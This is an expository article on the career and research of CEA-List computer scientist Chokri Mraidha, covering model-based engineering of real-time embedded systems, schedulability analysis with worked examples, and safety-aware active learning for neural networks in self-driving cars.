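# Chokri Mraidha: model-based engineering and the safety of AI-enabled systems

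## Career and the basics of model-based engineering

Chokri Mraidha is a computer scientist at CEA-List, a French public research institute at Paris-Saclay, south of Paris. He works on methods for designing the software inside machines such as cars, robots and drones, and for checking, before the machines run, that the software will behave as it should. His first indexed papers date from 2003 and concern modelling languages for embedded software, which is software built into a larger device. Since about 2021, many of his papers have been about systems that contain trained neural networks and the hazards these systems bring. He wrote nearly all of this work with colleagues and doctoral students, who share credit for the ideas.

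In model-based engineering, a team can examine a design before building it because someone has written down what each part is supposed to do. But no such description covers what a neural network should do with every camera image it might receive. Much of Mraidha's recent work is about how much of model-based engineering still applies when a system includes such a network.

### One small system

In a car's anti-lock brakes, for example, sensors measure how fast each wheel turns. The controller, a small computer, compares those speeds with the speed of the car. When a wheel is about to lock, it eases the pressure on that brake and then restores it, many times a second. Meanwhile, it also has to monitor the pedal, check its sensors for faults and send messages to the dashboard.

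In model-based engineering (also called model-driven engineering), a team first builds structured models of the system and then derives analyses, tests or code from them, rather than writing this program directly and trying it out in a car. Gérard's teaching slides, *UML2 et ses profils pour le temps-réel* (2005), describe an engineering model as a reduced representation that brings out the properties of interest from one viewpoint. For the brakes, one model might show the components and their connections. Another might show the controller's modes (idle, braking, anti-lock, fault) and the events that move it from one to the next. A third might show only the tasks, with how often each runs and how long it takes. Engineers can reason about these models because they leave out details such as the colour of the car and the chemistry of the brake pads.

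UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is the standard graphical notation for such models. It has diagrams for structure, modes and sequences of activity, but provides little for describing deadlines and processors. An extension called MARTE adds notation for both.

A drawing on a whiteboard would serve some of these purposes, but a model can also take a form that other programs can read. A program called a transformation can then turn it into a second model, suited to some analysis, or into code. Mzid (2014), in *Rétro-ingénierie des plateformes pour le déploiement des applications temps réel*, a doctoral thesis that Mraidha helped to supervise, explains the appeal historically. Operating systems freed programmers from the details of the hardware, but as operating systems multiplied, moving an application from one to another became laborious. The next step was to design the application without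 reference to any operating system and generate the specific version afterwards. A carmaker could then use one brake design in two cars with different electronics.

The brake controller is also a real-time system. In a thesis on formal methods, David (2001) defines correctness in such systems as correct responses at correct times. At 100 km/h a car covers about 14 centimetres in five milliseconds and 1.4 metres in fifty, so a command that is right after five milliseconds may be wrong after fifty. "Real-time" is closer in meaning to "predictable" than to "fast". A brake controller that usually responds in one millisecond but occasionally takes eighty is worse than one that always takes four. Engineers therefore care about the worst case, and they call a system schedulable when every task in it can always meet its deadline.

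Responding on time does not help if the wheel sensor is broken. The wider notion is dependability, the justified trust that a system will deliver its service. It covers reliability (the service continues without failure), availability (the service is ready when needed) and safety (nobody is harmed). These can conflict. A controller that switches off anti-lock braking at the first doubtful reading is fairly safe, since the driver keeps ordinary brakes, but it leaves the driver without anti-lock braking on icy roads, where it is most needed. A controller that ignores doubtful readings keeps the service available but is sometimes dangerous. IRT SystemX (2022), a French institute for digital engineering, adds maintainability and security, and criticises current methods for connecting dependability and security only weakly.

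### CEA-List and the career on record

CEA, the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission, is a public body with about 16,000 staff whose work ranges from defence and nuclear energy to industrial technology and basic science. CEA-List is its institute for digital systems, with sites at Paris-Saclay and Grenoble (CEA-List, 2024). For 2021, CEA-List (2022) reported 1,000 employees, 128 doctoral candidates, 100 European projects and an annual budget above €100 million. External sources supplied 78% of the budget, and the institute ran about 500 projects a year with industrial partners. This gives the institute good reason to prefer problems that a carmaker or a device manufacturer would recognise, and Mraidha's papers mostly address such problems.

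In the introduction to its 2025 scientific report, CEA-List puts software tools for modelling and simulation at the centre of its approach. It names artificial intelligence as another pillar and aims to make AI safer, more frugal and easier to build into industrial systems. LSEA, the Embedded and Autonomous Systems Design Laboratory, is the CEA-List laboratory closest to Mraidha's subjects. According to a job notice, CEA's *Research Engineer in Model-Based Safety Engineering for Autonomous Systems H/F* (2023), LSEA takes part in the Object Management Group, which is responsible for UML and MARTE, and in AUTOSAR, which sets software standards for cars. It also contributes to Papyrus, an open-source modelling tool. People at CEA-List therefore help to write the modelling languages they use in their published research, which gives them an unusual command of the details and a stake in the languages'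 success.

Mraidha received his doctorate in 2005 from the University of Évry-Val d'Essonne with a thesis titled *Modélisation exécutable et analyse de propriétés temps réel* ("Executable modelling and analysis of real-time properties"). *From Model-Driven Design to Resource Management for Distributed Embedded Systems* defines a real-time model as executable if it is deterministic and complete. A deterministic model always behaves the same way from the same starting situation, which requires an unambiguous modelling language. A complete model contains all the data needed to analyse its behaviour and to generate something that runs. Engineers can simulate or formally analyse an executable model of a brake, for example, before any brake is built. Most diagrams in most software projects are neither deterministic nor complete.

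In a sense, a trained neural network also passes both tests, since the same image gives the same output and the stored numbers are the whole program. But an engineer who runs it on one image learns very little about how it will handle the next, and there is no list of modes to work through. The old criteria relied on an unstated assumption that a person had chosen the behaviour and could say what it was for.

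By July 2020 Mraidha also held a habilitation, the French qualification for directing doctoral research. *Aide à la validation temporelle et au dimensionnement de systèmes temps réel* (Nguyen, 2020) lists him with that qualification on the thesis jury.

The publication list is the best guide to the rest of Mraidha's career. The bibliographic profile *Chokri Mraidha* lists at least 63 papers between 2003 and 2025. Rankless' *Chokri Mraidha*, another automatic profile, lists only 16, with 89 citations, as such counts depend heavily on the database. The longer list is better for seeing how the subjects changed, though titles give only a rough idea of a paper's content.

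Seven of the 63 papers, dated between 2003 and 2008, are about the modelling languages themselves. A 2004 paper proposes the "real-time object", a UML concept for software that does many things at once. A 2007 paper is about defining precisely what UML extensions mean when they run, and a 2008 paper presents a framework for executing MARTE models. Mraidha's main collaborators in these years were Sébastien Gérard and François Terrier, both of CEA-List.

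Mraidha's busiest period followed, with 25 papers from 2010 to 2015. Most of them use a model of a system to predict whether tasks will meet their deadlines, to decide how to spread functions over several processors in a car, or to generate efficient code. Sara Tucci-Piergiovanni became his main collaborator, and in 2011 the two of them and Gérard published Optimum, a method for timing analysis early in design. Mraidha also worked with DeJiu Chen, Henrik Lönn and Mark-Oliver Reiser. Several papers from this period use EAST-ADL, a language for describing the electronic architecture of cars.

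The eleven papers from 2016 to 2020 cover varied topics. Two apply model-driven methods to software agents that manage energy systems, one describes connecting business software to factory equipment, and another reports on developing an exhaust-treatment system with models in place of documents. Work on timing analysis also continues, now partly for programs described as flows of data.

Twenty papers date from 2021 to 2025. The change begins in 2021 with a review of ways to keep people involved in training autonomous systems and two papers that use machine learning to handle software requirements. Papers from 2022 and 2023 cover choosing training examples, identifying hazards and managing dependability while a system operates. A 2025 study examines how compression affects an image-and-text model. Mraidha's main collaborators in this work are Huascar Espinoza, Morayo Adedjouma and Fabio Arnez,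 and Terrier remains a collaborator. Mraidha also continues his earlier work, with papers on metamodels (models that define a modelling language) and on adding recorded knowledge to system models appearing in the same two years as the work on neural networks.

### Supervising and refereeing

Mzid defended her thesis on 12 May 2014, under a joint arrangement between the engineering school of Sfax in Tunisia and the Université de Bretagne Occidentale. Mohamed Abid and Jean-Philippe Babau directed it, and Mraidha supervised it at CEA-List. She lists six papers written with Mraidha, one of which was then under review.

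The thesis concerns the assumptions designers make about the operating system when they check a system's timing early in model-based engineering. They may assume, for instance, that it offers as many priority levels as the design needs. These assumptions usually stay implicit. If the real operating system does not meet them, a favourable timing result is invalid, and the team may find this out late. Mzid made the assumptions explicit by modelling both the platform assumed in the analysis and the real one. A tool then compares how the two schedule tasks, share resources and handle priorities. If the design fits the real platform, the tool generates a version for that operating system. Otherwise, it suggests repairs, such as merging two tasks to reduce the number of priority levels needed.

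She tried this on a controller for a Lego robot. The original design did not fit when the RTEMS operating system was restricted to three distinct priority levels. Merging tasks produced a design that did, and its timing was then checked again. The test was modest, and Mzid acknowledges that the method assumes a single processor, whereas cars and aircraft spread their software over many. Beyond robots too, a proof about a model applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model's assumptions hold there. For a learned component, the hardest assumption to check is that the road will resemble the training data.

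In 2020 Mraidha and Olivier H. Roux of the École Centrale de Nantes were the two referees for Thanh Dat Nguyen's thesis at ISAE-ENSMA, an aerospace engineering school near Poitiers. The thesis is about helping designers choose a timing analysis that suits their design, and its survey of earlier methods includes Optimum, which Mraidha had published in 2011.

More recently he has done similar service for AI safety. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists him on the programme committee of the workshop, which met in Jeju, South Korea, on 4 August 2024. At least two committee members read each of the 11 submissions, and the committee accepted eight. Adedjouma and Terrier were also on the committee, and Arnez and Espinoza were among the organisers. Espinoza was by then at Chips JU, a European body for semiconductor research.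 Mraidha's own papers had appeared at the 2022 and 2023 editions of the workshop.

The main focus there was engineering for particular products, which gives some indication of what "AI safety" means in his work. The committee included people from Renault, BMW, Audi, NVIDIA and NASA as well as universities, and the accepted papers covered topics such as self-driving cars that run several networks side by side and object detectors that survive hardware errors. The organisers also included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a group better known for its concern with catastrophic risk, and their list of questions extended to ethics and general-purpose systems.

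### European projects

European research programmes have funded some of Mraidha's recent work. TAILOR, a network for research on trustworthy AI that combines learning, optimisation and reasoning, part-funded one of the 2022 papers. Mraidha also worked on medicine in two further projects.

MedSecurance is about connected medical devices, such as wearable monitors that send a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen to a clinic. The project was motivated by security risks that grow with the number of these devices, according to *Advanced Security-for-safety Assurance for Medical Device IoT* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. The project's phrase "security-for-safety" makes the connection that IRT SystemX found lacking. If an intruder can alter a reading, a doctor may give the wrong treatment, and a safety case that considers only accidental faults will miss this danger. European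 University Cyprus' *Advanced Security-for-safety Assurance for Medical Device IoT* lists the project's dates as 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025 and its partners as the European Federation for Medical Informatics (EFMI), the University of Warwick and The Open Group, a standards consortium. Mraidha co-wrote the paper that presented the project at a medical informatics conference in Gothenburg in 2023.

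A company seeking approval for a medical device that uses machine learning has to show a regulator that the device works. This requires patient data, which are scarce, private and uneven in quality. According to EFMI (2024), the INSAFEDARE project studies how synthetic datasets (records that an algorithm generates to resemble real ones) could help establish confidence in a device before formal certification begins. It also aims to support surveillance of devices throughout their lives, so that the assessment of a product already in use can change when a new dataset is published. CORDIS lists four technical parts: a framework for judging data quality, another for combining datasets, new algorithms for generating synthetic data, and measures of a dataset based on regulatory requirements.

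The partners again include EFMI, Warwick and The Open Group, along with Leiden University Medical Center, the Dutch synthetic-data company Syntho and a certification firm in Cyprus. CEA-List's part shows in the project's paper, *INSAFEDARE Project* (Gallos, Matragkas and colleagues, 2024), which lists Nicholas Matragkas of CEA-List second and Mraidha last. With twenty authors over five pages, the paper serves to announce a programme and is not evidence of what any one author contributed.

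An algorithm that learns from real patients will reproduce common cases best, but regulators worry most about rare ones. Synthetic records can fill a gap in a dataset only if someone knows that the gap exists and what belongs there, so the framework for judging data quality has to be applied before the generator can be of much use.

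## Predicting timing from design models

A brake controller can fail on the road even when separate tests have confirmed that each of its functions computes the right answer. The functions share a processor, so one that is ready to run may have to wait for others, and the length of the wait depends on which of them start at the same moment. A team can test a prototype for weeks without hitting the worst combination. A team that finds the fault after coding can seldom fix it in one place. It may have to regroup the functions, change their priorities or fit a faster processor, and then repeat its tests.

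Grouping and priorities are design decisions, so in principle a team could work out their effects before writing the code. CEA's researchers first needed a way to represent these decisions in a UML model.

### ACCORD/UML and the real-time object

*MDE Benefits for Distributed, Real Time and Embedded Systems* (Terrier and Gerard, 2006) describes their method, ACCORD/UML. Engineers first rewrite the requirements as scenarios in which the system is a black box that exchanges messages with its surroundings. They then model the system's internal parts and their behaviour. Later, a tool generates a program with several tasks from the same model.

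When several tasks run at once, one may read a set of sensor values while another is halfway through updating them, and so get a mixture of old and new values. Programmers usually prevent this with locks that they manage by hand. Mistakes in the locking are hard to reproduce because their effects depend on the exact timing of the tasks.

The real-time object relieves the designer of this work. It extends UML's "active object", which can process messages in parallel with other objects, and combines data and operations with the code that controls access to them. Other parts of the system request an operation by sending the object a message. The object keeps the message in a mailbox until the operation can run without conflicting with those already running, then gives the operation a thread, a separate line of execution. Several operations may read the object's data at the same time, but one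 that changes the data gets exclusive access. Idoudi, Duvallet and Sadeg based a related design on a 1997 version of the idea. In their design, the object releases the thread when the operation ends, but a periodic operation keeps its thread between runs.

Each message can also carry a deadline. Standard UML does not specify which waiting message an object should handle first, but in ACCORD/UML the object handles the one with the earliest deadline. Terrier and Gerard give the example of a speed regulator for a car. The designer gives the regulating loop a rate of 100 Hz and the start-up scenario a deadline of 100 ms, so the system must finish responding to a start request within 100 ms of its arrival. The designer also describes the calculation, which compares the car's speed with a target and sends a command to the motor. The ACCORD software supplies the threads and the access control.

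Terrier and Gerard's behaviour diagrams draw on earlier work, including Mraidha, Gérard and colleagues (2003), *A Two-Aspect Approach for a Clearer Behavior Model*. ACCORD/UML separates an object's control logic (which requests it accepts in which state) from its calculations, so an engineer can replace the speed calculation without redrawing the states. *A UML-Based Concept for High Concurrency: The Real-Time Object*, a 2004 paper listed in *Chokri Mraidha*, is about the object itself. The MARTE standard later included a similar idea. OMG's *Reference MARTE Tutorial* (2007) describes a "real-time unit" that generalises UML's active object, and gives ACCORD as an example of existing active objects.

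However, a designer can label a scenario with a 100 ms limit that the system cannot meet. If the work takes 120 ms, no ordering of the messages will help, and the designer needs a calculation to find this out.

### Calculating a response time

A task's response time runs from the moment it is ready to start until it finishes. Take a single processor on which each task has a fixed priority and a more urgent task interrupts a less urgent one at once. Engineers then find the worst case from this equation:

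$$R = C + \sum_{j} \left\lceil \frac{R}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j$$

C is the task's own worst-case execution time, and the sum covers every task j with a higher priority. Task j starts every T<sub>j</sub> milliseconds and runs for at most C<sub>j</sub>. The fraction, rounded up, is the number of times task j can start within R milliseconds if all the tasks start together, which is the worst case. R appears on both sides because a longer R allows more interruptions. Engineers therefore begin with R = C and recalculate until R stops changing or exceeds the deadline.

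The following example is a standard illustration and does not come from Mraidha's papers. Three tasks, in order of priority, have execution times of 1, 2 and 3 ms and periods of 4, 6 and 12 ms. Each must finish before its next start, so the deadlines equal the periods. For the third task, the calculation goes like this:

| Trial R (ms) | Starts of task 1 | Starts of task 2 | New R (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
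| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |

The value settles at 10 ms, inside the deadline of 12 ms. If the first task's execution time rises from 1 ms to 2 ms, the trial values become 3, 7, 11 and 13, so the third task misses its deadline even though its code has not changed. Reordering the priorities would not help, because the three tasks now need 13 ms of processor time in every 12 ms.

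### Optimum

This calculation needs a list of tasks, which traditionally comes late in the design work. A designer builds the whole design from experience and then looks for a test that fits it. Mraidha, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Gerard (2014) object in *Schedulability Analysis at Early Design Stages with MARTE* that there may be no usable test for the finished design, and that even if there is one, the designer may want to compare several designs before choosing one. Their method, *Optimum* (2011), therefore starts from the timing requirements and builds only designs that a known test can handle.

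Optimum takes its notation from MARTE, which the Object Management Group adopted in June 2007 to replace an earlier, more limited extension of UML. Gérard and Selic (2008) explain in *The UML – MARTE Standardized Profile* that MARTE adds no new analysis techniques. Engineers annotate a UML model with figures such as execution times, a converter passes these to an existing analysis tool, and a second converter can put the results back into the model. The annotations also support other kinds of analysis. In *Using MDE and Priority Time Petri Nets for the schedulability analysis*, Hadj Kacem, Mahfoudhi and colleagues, including Mraidha (2012), translated annotated diagrams into Petri nets, a mathematical notation for concurrent processes. MARTE has 158 concepts, some of them nearly synonymous, and does not specify a method for using them. Optimum uses 14 and adds rules for combining them.

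The engineer first draws a workload model made up of scenarios. Each scenario is a chain of functions that begins with an outside event, such as the arrival of a sensor reading. The engineer specifies the event's period, or the shortest gap between occurrences if the event is irregular, and a deadline for the whole chain. The engineer also sets a time budget for each function on a particular type of processor.

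The second step turns the workload into tasks. In the simplest version, each chain becomes one task and all the tasks run on one processor. A task's execution time is the sum of its functions' budgets, and tasks that start more often get higher priority. If two chains share a function, a lock prevents both tasks from running it at once. An outside tool then calculates the worst-case response time of each task, including time spent waiting for a lock. The design passes if every chain meets its deadline. The engineer can keep several candidate designs, each with its own results.

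*Embedded Systems Development* (Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, Zeng and colleagues, 2014), the volume that contains the chapter on Optimum, includes a brake example with two chains. The first runs every 60 ms and has a deadline of 60 ms. It processes sensor data (17 ms) and runs the anti-lock function (13 ms). The second checks for faults (9 ms) and then runs the same anti-lock function. The event that triggers it occurs at most once every 100 ms, and its deadline is 100 ms.

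The braking task takes 30 ms to run. In the worst case, the diagnosis task has just entered the anti-lock function when the braking task needs it, so the braking task waits 13 ms and finishes after 43 ms. The diagnosis task takes 22 ms and may have to wait for one full run of the braking task, so it finishes after 52 ms. Both meet their deadlines. One diagram in the chapter shows periods of 100 and 200 ms instead, but these would give the same results.

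These results depend on the budgets, which are still estimates. If the anti-lock function took 17 ms instead of 13, the diagnosis task would finish after 60 ms. At 18 ms, the diagnosis task would not finish before the braking task started again, so it would have to wait for a second braking run and its response time would jump to 97 ms. At 20 ms, the diagnosis task would miss its deadline. Because a small error in an estimate can cause a large error in the result, a team has to repeat the analysis once it can measure the real code. Even measurement may miss the slowest case, because a program's running time can vary with its input and with what is in the processor's fast memory.

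Mraidha and colleagues call Optimum the first method of its kind to use a standard specialisation of UML. They also discuss a 2009 thesis that used MARTE for schedulability analysis, but its models were specific to one analysis tool, whereas theirs are tool-independent. They report successful use in two automotive research projects, INTERESTED and EDONA, but give no figures. The brake example shows that the method works on two tasks, but not how many timing faults it would prevent in a full-sized car or how much effort it would save.

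The method also excludes designs in which a task must wait for all of its predecessors to finish, as a controller might when it needs readings from four wheels. In the model, a task may start when any one of its predecessors finishes. The chapter omits the excluded designs partly because the available test did not fully support them.

### Several processors

A modern car has many processors, so timing depends on where each function runs. EAST-ADL, the language for describing car electronics, lets engineers state timing requirements before they assign functions to processors. In another chapter of Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues' volume, Qureshi, Chen, Persson and Törngren check such requirements for a brake-by-wire system, in which signals replace the mechanical link between pedal and brakes.

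One function calculates the requested braking torque every 10 ms and takes up to 5 ms. A second divides the torque among the wheels every 20 ms and takes up to 6 ms. Anti-lock functions at the wheels take up to 3 ms each. The brakes must respond within 50 ms of the torque calculation. The authors translated part of this description by hand into timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, and used a program called UPPAAL to search for a violation. It found none, and the check took less than a second.

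At this level of design, the functions run in parallel and never wait for a processor. If one processor ran all six, and each wheel function ran every 20 ms, the load would be 140%: 50% for the torque calculation, 30% for the division among wheels and 60% for the four wheel functions. Moving the wheel functions to other processors would reduce the load on the first to 80%. The requirements can therefore be consistent even when a particular choice of hardware cannot meet them. Qureshi and colleagues note that scheduling analysis needs extra detail, for which they cite a 2010 paper, co-written by Mraidha, that adds MARTE to EAST-ADL.

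Mraidha's later papers move from checking a given design to finding a good one. *Chokri Mraidha* lists *Automatic optimisation of system architectures using EAST-ADL* (2013) and *A two-step optimization technique* (2013). The second paper's full title names three decisions for distributed systems: which processor runs each function, which functions are grouped into one task, and which tasks take priority. A 2014 paper extends response-time analysis for the same purpose.

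This calls for a computer. Six functions can be placed on three processors in 729 ways, and thirty functions on five processors in almost 10<sup>21</sup>, not counting the choice of priorities. The decisions also affect one another. Moving a function to a less busy processor may shorten its wait but add a message across the car's network, and a late result on one processor delays the tasks that need it on another.

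Merging even two tasks can overload the processor. In the three-task example above, merging the second and third tasks and running all their code every 6 ms would raise the load from 83% to 108%. Mzid's thesis uses merging to fit a design to an operating system with few priority levels. It expresses the choice of tasks as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

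### From the model to the machine

A design that meets its deadlines in analysis must still run on a real operating system. Mzid, Mraidha and colleagues, in *A MDD Approach for RTOS Integration on Valid Real-Time Design Model*, began with a four-task design that met all its deadlines in Optimum. Two of the tasks had the same priority, which some operating systems do not allow. For those systems, their method warns the designer, proposes separate priorities and calls for a new timing analysis, because the change may delay one of the tasks.

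The four-task design passed these checks for RTEMS, an operating system with 255 priority levels. RTEMS has no built-in periodic task, so the researchers made one from an ordinary task, a clock and a timer. Their checks also cover the number of tasks and timer precision.

None of these calculations depends on what a function computes. In the brake example, the analysis represents the anti-lock function only as 13 ms of processor time and a lock. The result would be the same for a faulty version that released the wrong brake in 13 ms, or for a trained neural network that misread the road in 13 ms.

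## Choosing training data with safety in mind

Whether a network interprets the road correctly depends largely on its training examples. Prajit T. Rajendran's dblp bibliography lists five papers on training that Mraidha wrote with Rajendran, Huascar Espinoza and Agnes Delaborde between 2021 and 2023. Delaborde works at LNE, the French national laboratory for metrology and testing. Most of the papers start from the problem that people understand traffic in ways a network may not, but nobody can inspect millions of images.

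### Letting a person intervene

*Human-in-the-Loop Learning Methods Toward Safe DL-Based Autonomous Systems* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways of involving people in training deep-learning systems. The data that people provide may differ from the data the system later receives. Careful drivers, for example, seldom demonstrate how to recover from a skid. Training also takes a long time, which makes constant supervision expensive, and people handle unforeseen situations imperfectly.

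Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had already looked at the cost of supervision in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, in *Trial without Error*. A person ready to step in at every moment can prevent the program from taking harmful actions, but this was prohibitively expensive with the algorithms of the time, so they combined human oversight with a trained model.

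*Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar approach for self-driving cars. The method starts with recorded driving or human demonstrations, since learning from nothing would take too long and involve unsafe exploration. An anomaly detector picks out unusual samples, and a person sorts them into correct ones, such as a swerve around a fallen branch, and erroneous ones, such as a drift across a lane marking. The correct samples help to train the driving policy, which selects an action in each situation. The erroneous ones, together with a model of how the surroundings change, help to predict future anomalies.

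The car then starts to explore, and the predicted anomaly scores influence what it does. The researchers sketched three versions:

- In safe self-exploration, the car takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.
- In learning from intervention, it follows its own policy unless an "oracle", such as a human driver, steps in.
- In joint execution, control goes to either the car's policy or the oracle, depending on which has the lower predicted risk.

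Rajendran and colleagues called this a position paper. They planned to judge the method by the quality and quantity of its data, safety and performance, and users' trust, but their slides for the March 2022 workshop contain no measurements. The predictor learns from mistakes that a person has already recognised, so its score may be meaningless in a situation unlike any of them. The "least risky" action would then be close to a random choice.

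### Four kinds of blindspot

The next paper covers a narrower task than driving, recognising the colour of a traffic light in a camera image. A team may have millions of unlabelled images but only enough money to label a few thousand. In active learning, an algorithm picks the images that a person should label next. The team retrains the network on the new labels, and the algorithm picks again.

Active learning algorithms usually pick images that the network is uncertain about or that differ from the existing training data. *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment* (Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues, 2022) argues that these two criteria miss many dangerous cases. It distinguishes four kinds of blindspots, or weaknesses that may harm a network's performance in unfamiliar situations.

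Model blindspots are images on which the network is unsure of its answer. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when the network gives nearly all the probability to one answer and high when it spreads the probability out:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{c} p_i \log p_i$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the network gives to class i, and c is the number of classes. The logarithm is to base c, so entropy runs from 0 to 1. If the network gives an image 98% for red and 1% each for orange and green, the entropy is about 0.10. If it gives 40%, 35% and 25%, the entropy is 0.98, and the image is a good candidate for labelling.

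Data blindspots are regions that the training set does not cover. If every training image was taken in daytime, a night image is suspect even when the network's entropy is low. To find such images, the researchers take the activations of a late layer of the network, calculate each one's Z-score from its mean and standard deviation over the training data, and average the scores. Their printed formula does not take absolute values, so an activation three standard deviations above the mean would cancel one three below it. A working implementation would presumably correct this.

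The blindspots that people identify depend on knowledge of traffic. Suppose an image shows one light for cars turning left and another for cars going straight on. A person can tell that a car in the rightmost lane cannot turn left, so only the second light applies. A network that has learned to match colours to labels may not be able to make this inference.

Safety blindspots are images whose misclassification could endanger the whole car. The categories overlap, since an image may be both unfamiliar and dangerous. Finding images in the last two categories requires information that entropy and distance do not provide. Rajendran and colleagues propose to get it from the people who label the images.

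### Ambiguity and criticality

Annotators could simply throw out every confusing image, but the training set would then lose much of its variety. Rajendran and colleagues instead ask them to rate each image's perceptual ambiguity, or how hard it is for a person to label, on five levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Very low | The label is easy to identify |
| Low | There are distracting features, but the image is still easy to classify |
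| Medium | The label is somewhat ambiguous |
| High | Obstructions and ambiguities make the image hard to classify |
| Very high | The image is a corner case (a rare and awkward situation) with safety implications |

The top level, "very high", requires an image to be baffling and to have safety implications, so a baffling image of a light on an empty road has no obvious place on the scale.

A separate criticality score is meant to capture the danger. The annotator first estimates how a misclassification would affect the risk of an accident, choosing from "Negligible", "Light", "Severe" and "Fatal". Reading a red light as green is usually worse than the reverse, and a pedestrian crossing makes it worse still. Unless the answer is "Negligible", the annotator then says whether anything visible might make the light hard to identify, such as bad weather or a dirty camera, and identifies each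 factor. The score is

$$\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k e_k\right) \times s$$

where f<sub>k</sub> is 1 if factor k is present and 0 if it is absent, e<sub>k</sub> is the factor's exposure value, and s is the severity. An expert sets the exposure values in advance, and the annotator does not see them.

The paper assigns a number only to "Negligible", which counts as zero. In this invented example, "Light", "Severe" and "Fatal" count as 1, 2 and 3. An image shows a red light against a low sun, with a branch in front of part of the lamp. The glare has an exposure value of 0.3 and the branch 0.5, and the annotator chooses "Severe". The score is (0.3 + 0.5) × 2 = 1.6.

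A sharp daytime image of a red light at a busy crossing scores 0 × 3 = 0, because the annotator rates it "Fatal" but sees nothing that could disturb the identification. An image of a traffic light in glare at a deserted junction, rated "Light", scores 0.3 and goes ahead of it in the queue.

There is a case for this result, since risk combines the severity of an outcome with its probability. A network will probably classify a clear image correctly, so paying to label it may waste money. But the exposure value measures what looks difficult to a person, and networks also fail on images that people find easy. A network that has learned an accidental cue, such as the colour of the pole, may misclassify a clear image. The score would then be zero for a fatal error that no annotator could foresee, which seems a poor property for a safety measure. Adding a small constant to the exposure sum would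 fix this. With a constant of 0.1, the "Fatal" image would score 0.3 instead of zero.

The exposure sum is also not a probability, though Rajendran and colleagues describe exposure as the estimated probability of a failure. The sum can exceed 1, since three factors at 0.5 each give 1.5. The score can rank images, but it does not measure expected harm.

The algorithm needs these ratings to decide which images to show annotators, but the annotators can only rate images they have seen. Rajendran and colleagues therefore train two small networks to predict ambiguity and severity and eventually replace the human ratings. A network that keeps learning tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, one buffer holds varied examples that the small network rates correctly, and another collects those on which it disagrees with the annotator. When the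 second buffer is full, the network retrains on both. The most varied examples from the two then refill the first buffer, and the second is emptied.

These small networks could take their input from the internal features of the traffic-light classifier, which would save computation. But a classifier that learns only the colours of lights is unlikely to represent pedestrian crossings, and the severity of an error may depend on whether there is a crossing.

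### Scoring the result

Ordinary accuracy counts every image equally. For their planned experiment, Rajendran and colleagues propose a safety-weighted accuracy:

$$\frac{\sum_k sil_k \, c_k}{\sum_k sil_k}$$

Here c<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the network classifies image k correctly and 0 otherwise. The weight sil<sub>k</sub> runs from 1 to 4 and comes from the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. A safety expert works out the weights from a hazard analysis and the conditions visible in each image.

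Suppose three images have weights of 4, 1 and 1. If the network misclassifies only the first, its plain accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, but its safety-weighted accuracy is (0 + 1 + 1)/6, or 33%. If it misclassifies only the second, its plain accuracy is still 67%, but its safety-weighted accuracy is 83%.

The weighting is fairly mild, however. On a test set with 1,000 images of weight 1 and ten of weight 4, a network that gets only the ten dangerous images wrong still scores 1,000/1,040, or 96%. In IEC 61508, each level requires a failure rate about ten times lower than the level below, so weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would follow the standard more closely. If the ten dangerous images had weight 1,000, the same network would score 9%.

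The researchers planned to divide the unlabelled images into batches and send a fixed percentage of each batch to annotators. They would compare six ways of choosing the images: at random, by entropy, by distance, by ambiguity, by criticality, and by the average of the last four scores. The paper does not put the four scores on a common scale, so the score with the widest range would tend to dominate the average.

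Besides safety-weighted accuracy, they planned to measure how far entropy fell on the test set and to calculate the F1-score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. Another measure, "query relevance", compares the average scores of the images people labelled with those of the rest. The combined method picks the images with the highest average scores, so it would almost inevitably do well on this measure. Safety-weighted accuracy on a separate test set would be a much better test.

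This was also a position paper, and no results from the experiment seem to have followed. A second profile, *Prajit T. Rajendran*, lists publications up to 2025 but includes neither a report on the traffic-light experiment nor a doctoral thesis. Apart from the five papers with Mraidha, all its entries concern video. Such lists can miss a thesis, but the published record contains no test of the criticality score.

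### Unknown unknowns

The 2023 work did include experiments on unknown unknowns, which are inputs on which a network is both wrong and confident. The criticality score handles these inputs badly. The network's predictions on them have low entropy, so an algorithm that selects for uncertainty misses them.

Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*, introduced a detector called U3DAL. It works on a stream: images arrive one at a time, and the algorithm has to decide at once whether to ask for a label. Algorithms of this kind often use two thresholds, one for uncertainty (U) and one for distance from the training data (D). U3DAL reuses them. It flags an image as a likely unknown unknown when

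$$H_{norm} < U \quad \text{and} \quad d_{norm} > D$$

where H<sub>norm</sub> and d<sub>norm</sub> are the entropy and the distance, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the current range of values. High confidence is reasonable on a familiar image and suspicious on an unfamiliar one. The detector needs no examples of unknown unknowns and adds little computation, since the active-learning algorithm can already calculate both numbers.

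The researchers tested the method on 9,000 images in 15 classes from Mini Imagenet, a collection of ordinary photographs. They used 1,000 labelled images to train a classifier built on MobileNet, a small image network, and another 1,000 for validation. They fed in the rest as a stream, with a budget of 4,000 labels, and retrained the classifier after every 1,000. The anomalies, which the classifier never trained on, were 759 images of the same 15 classes from Imagenet-A, a dataset of natural photographs selected because they mislead classifiers.

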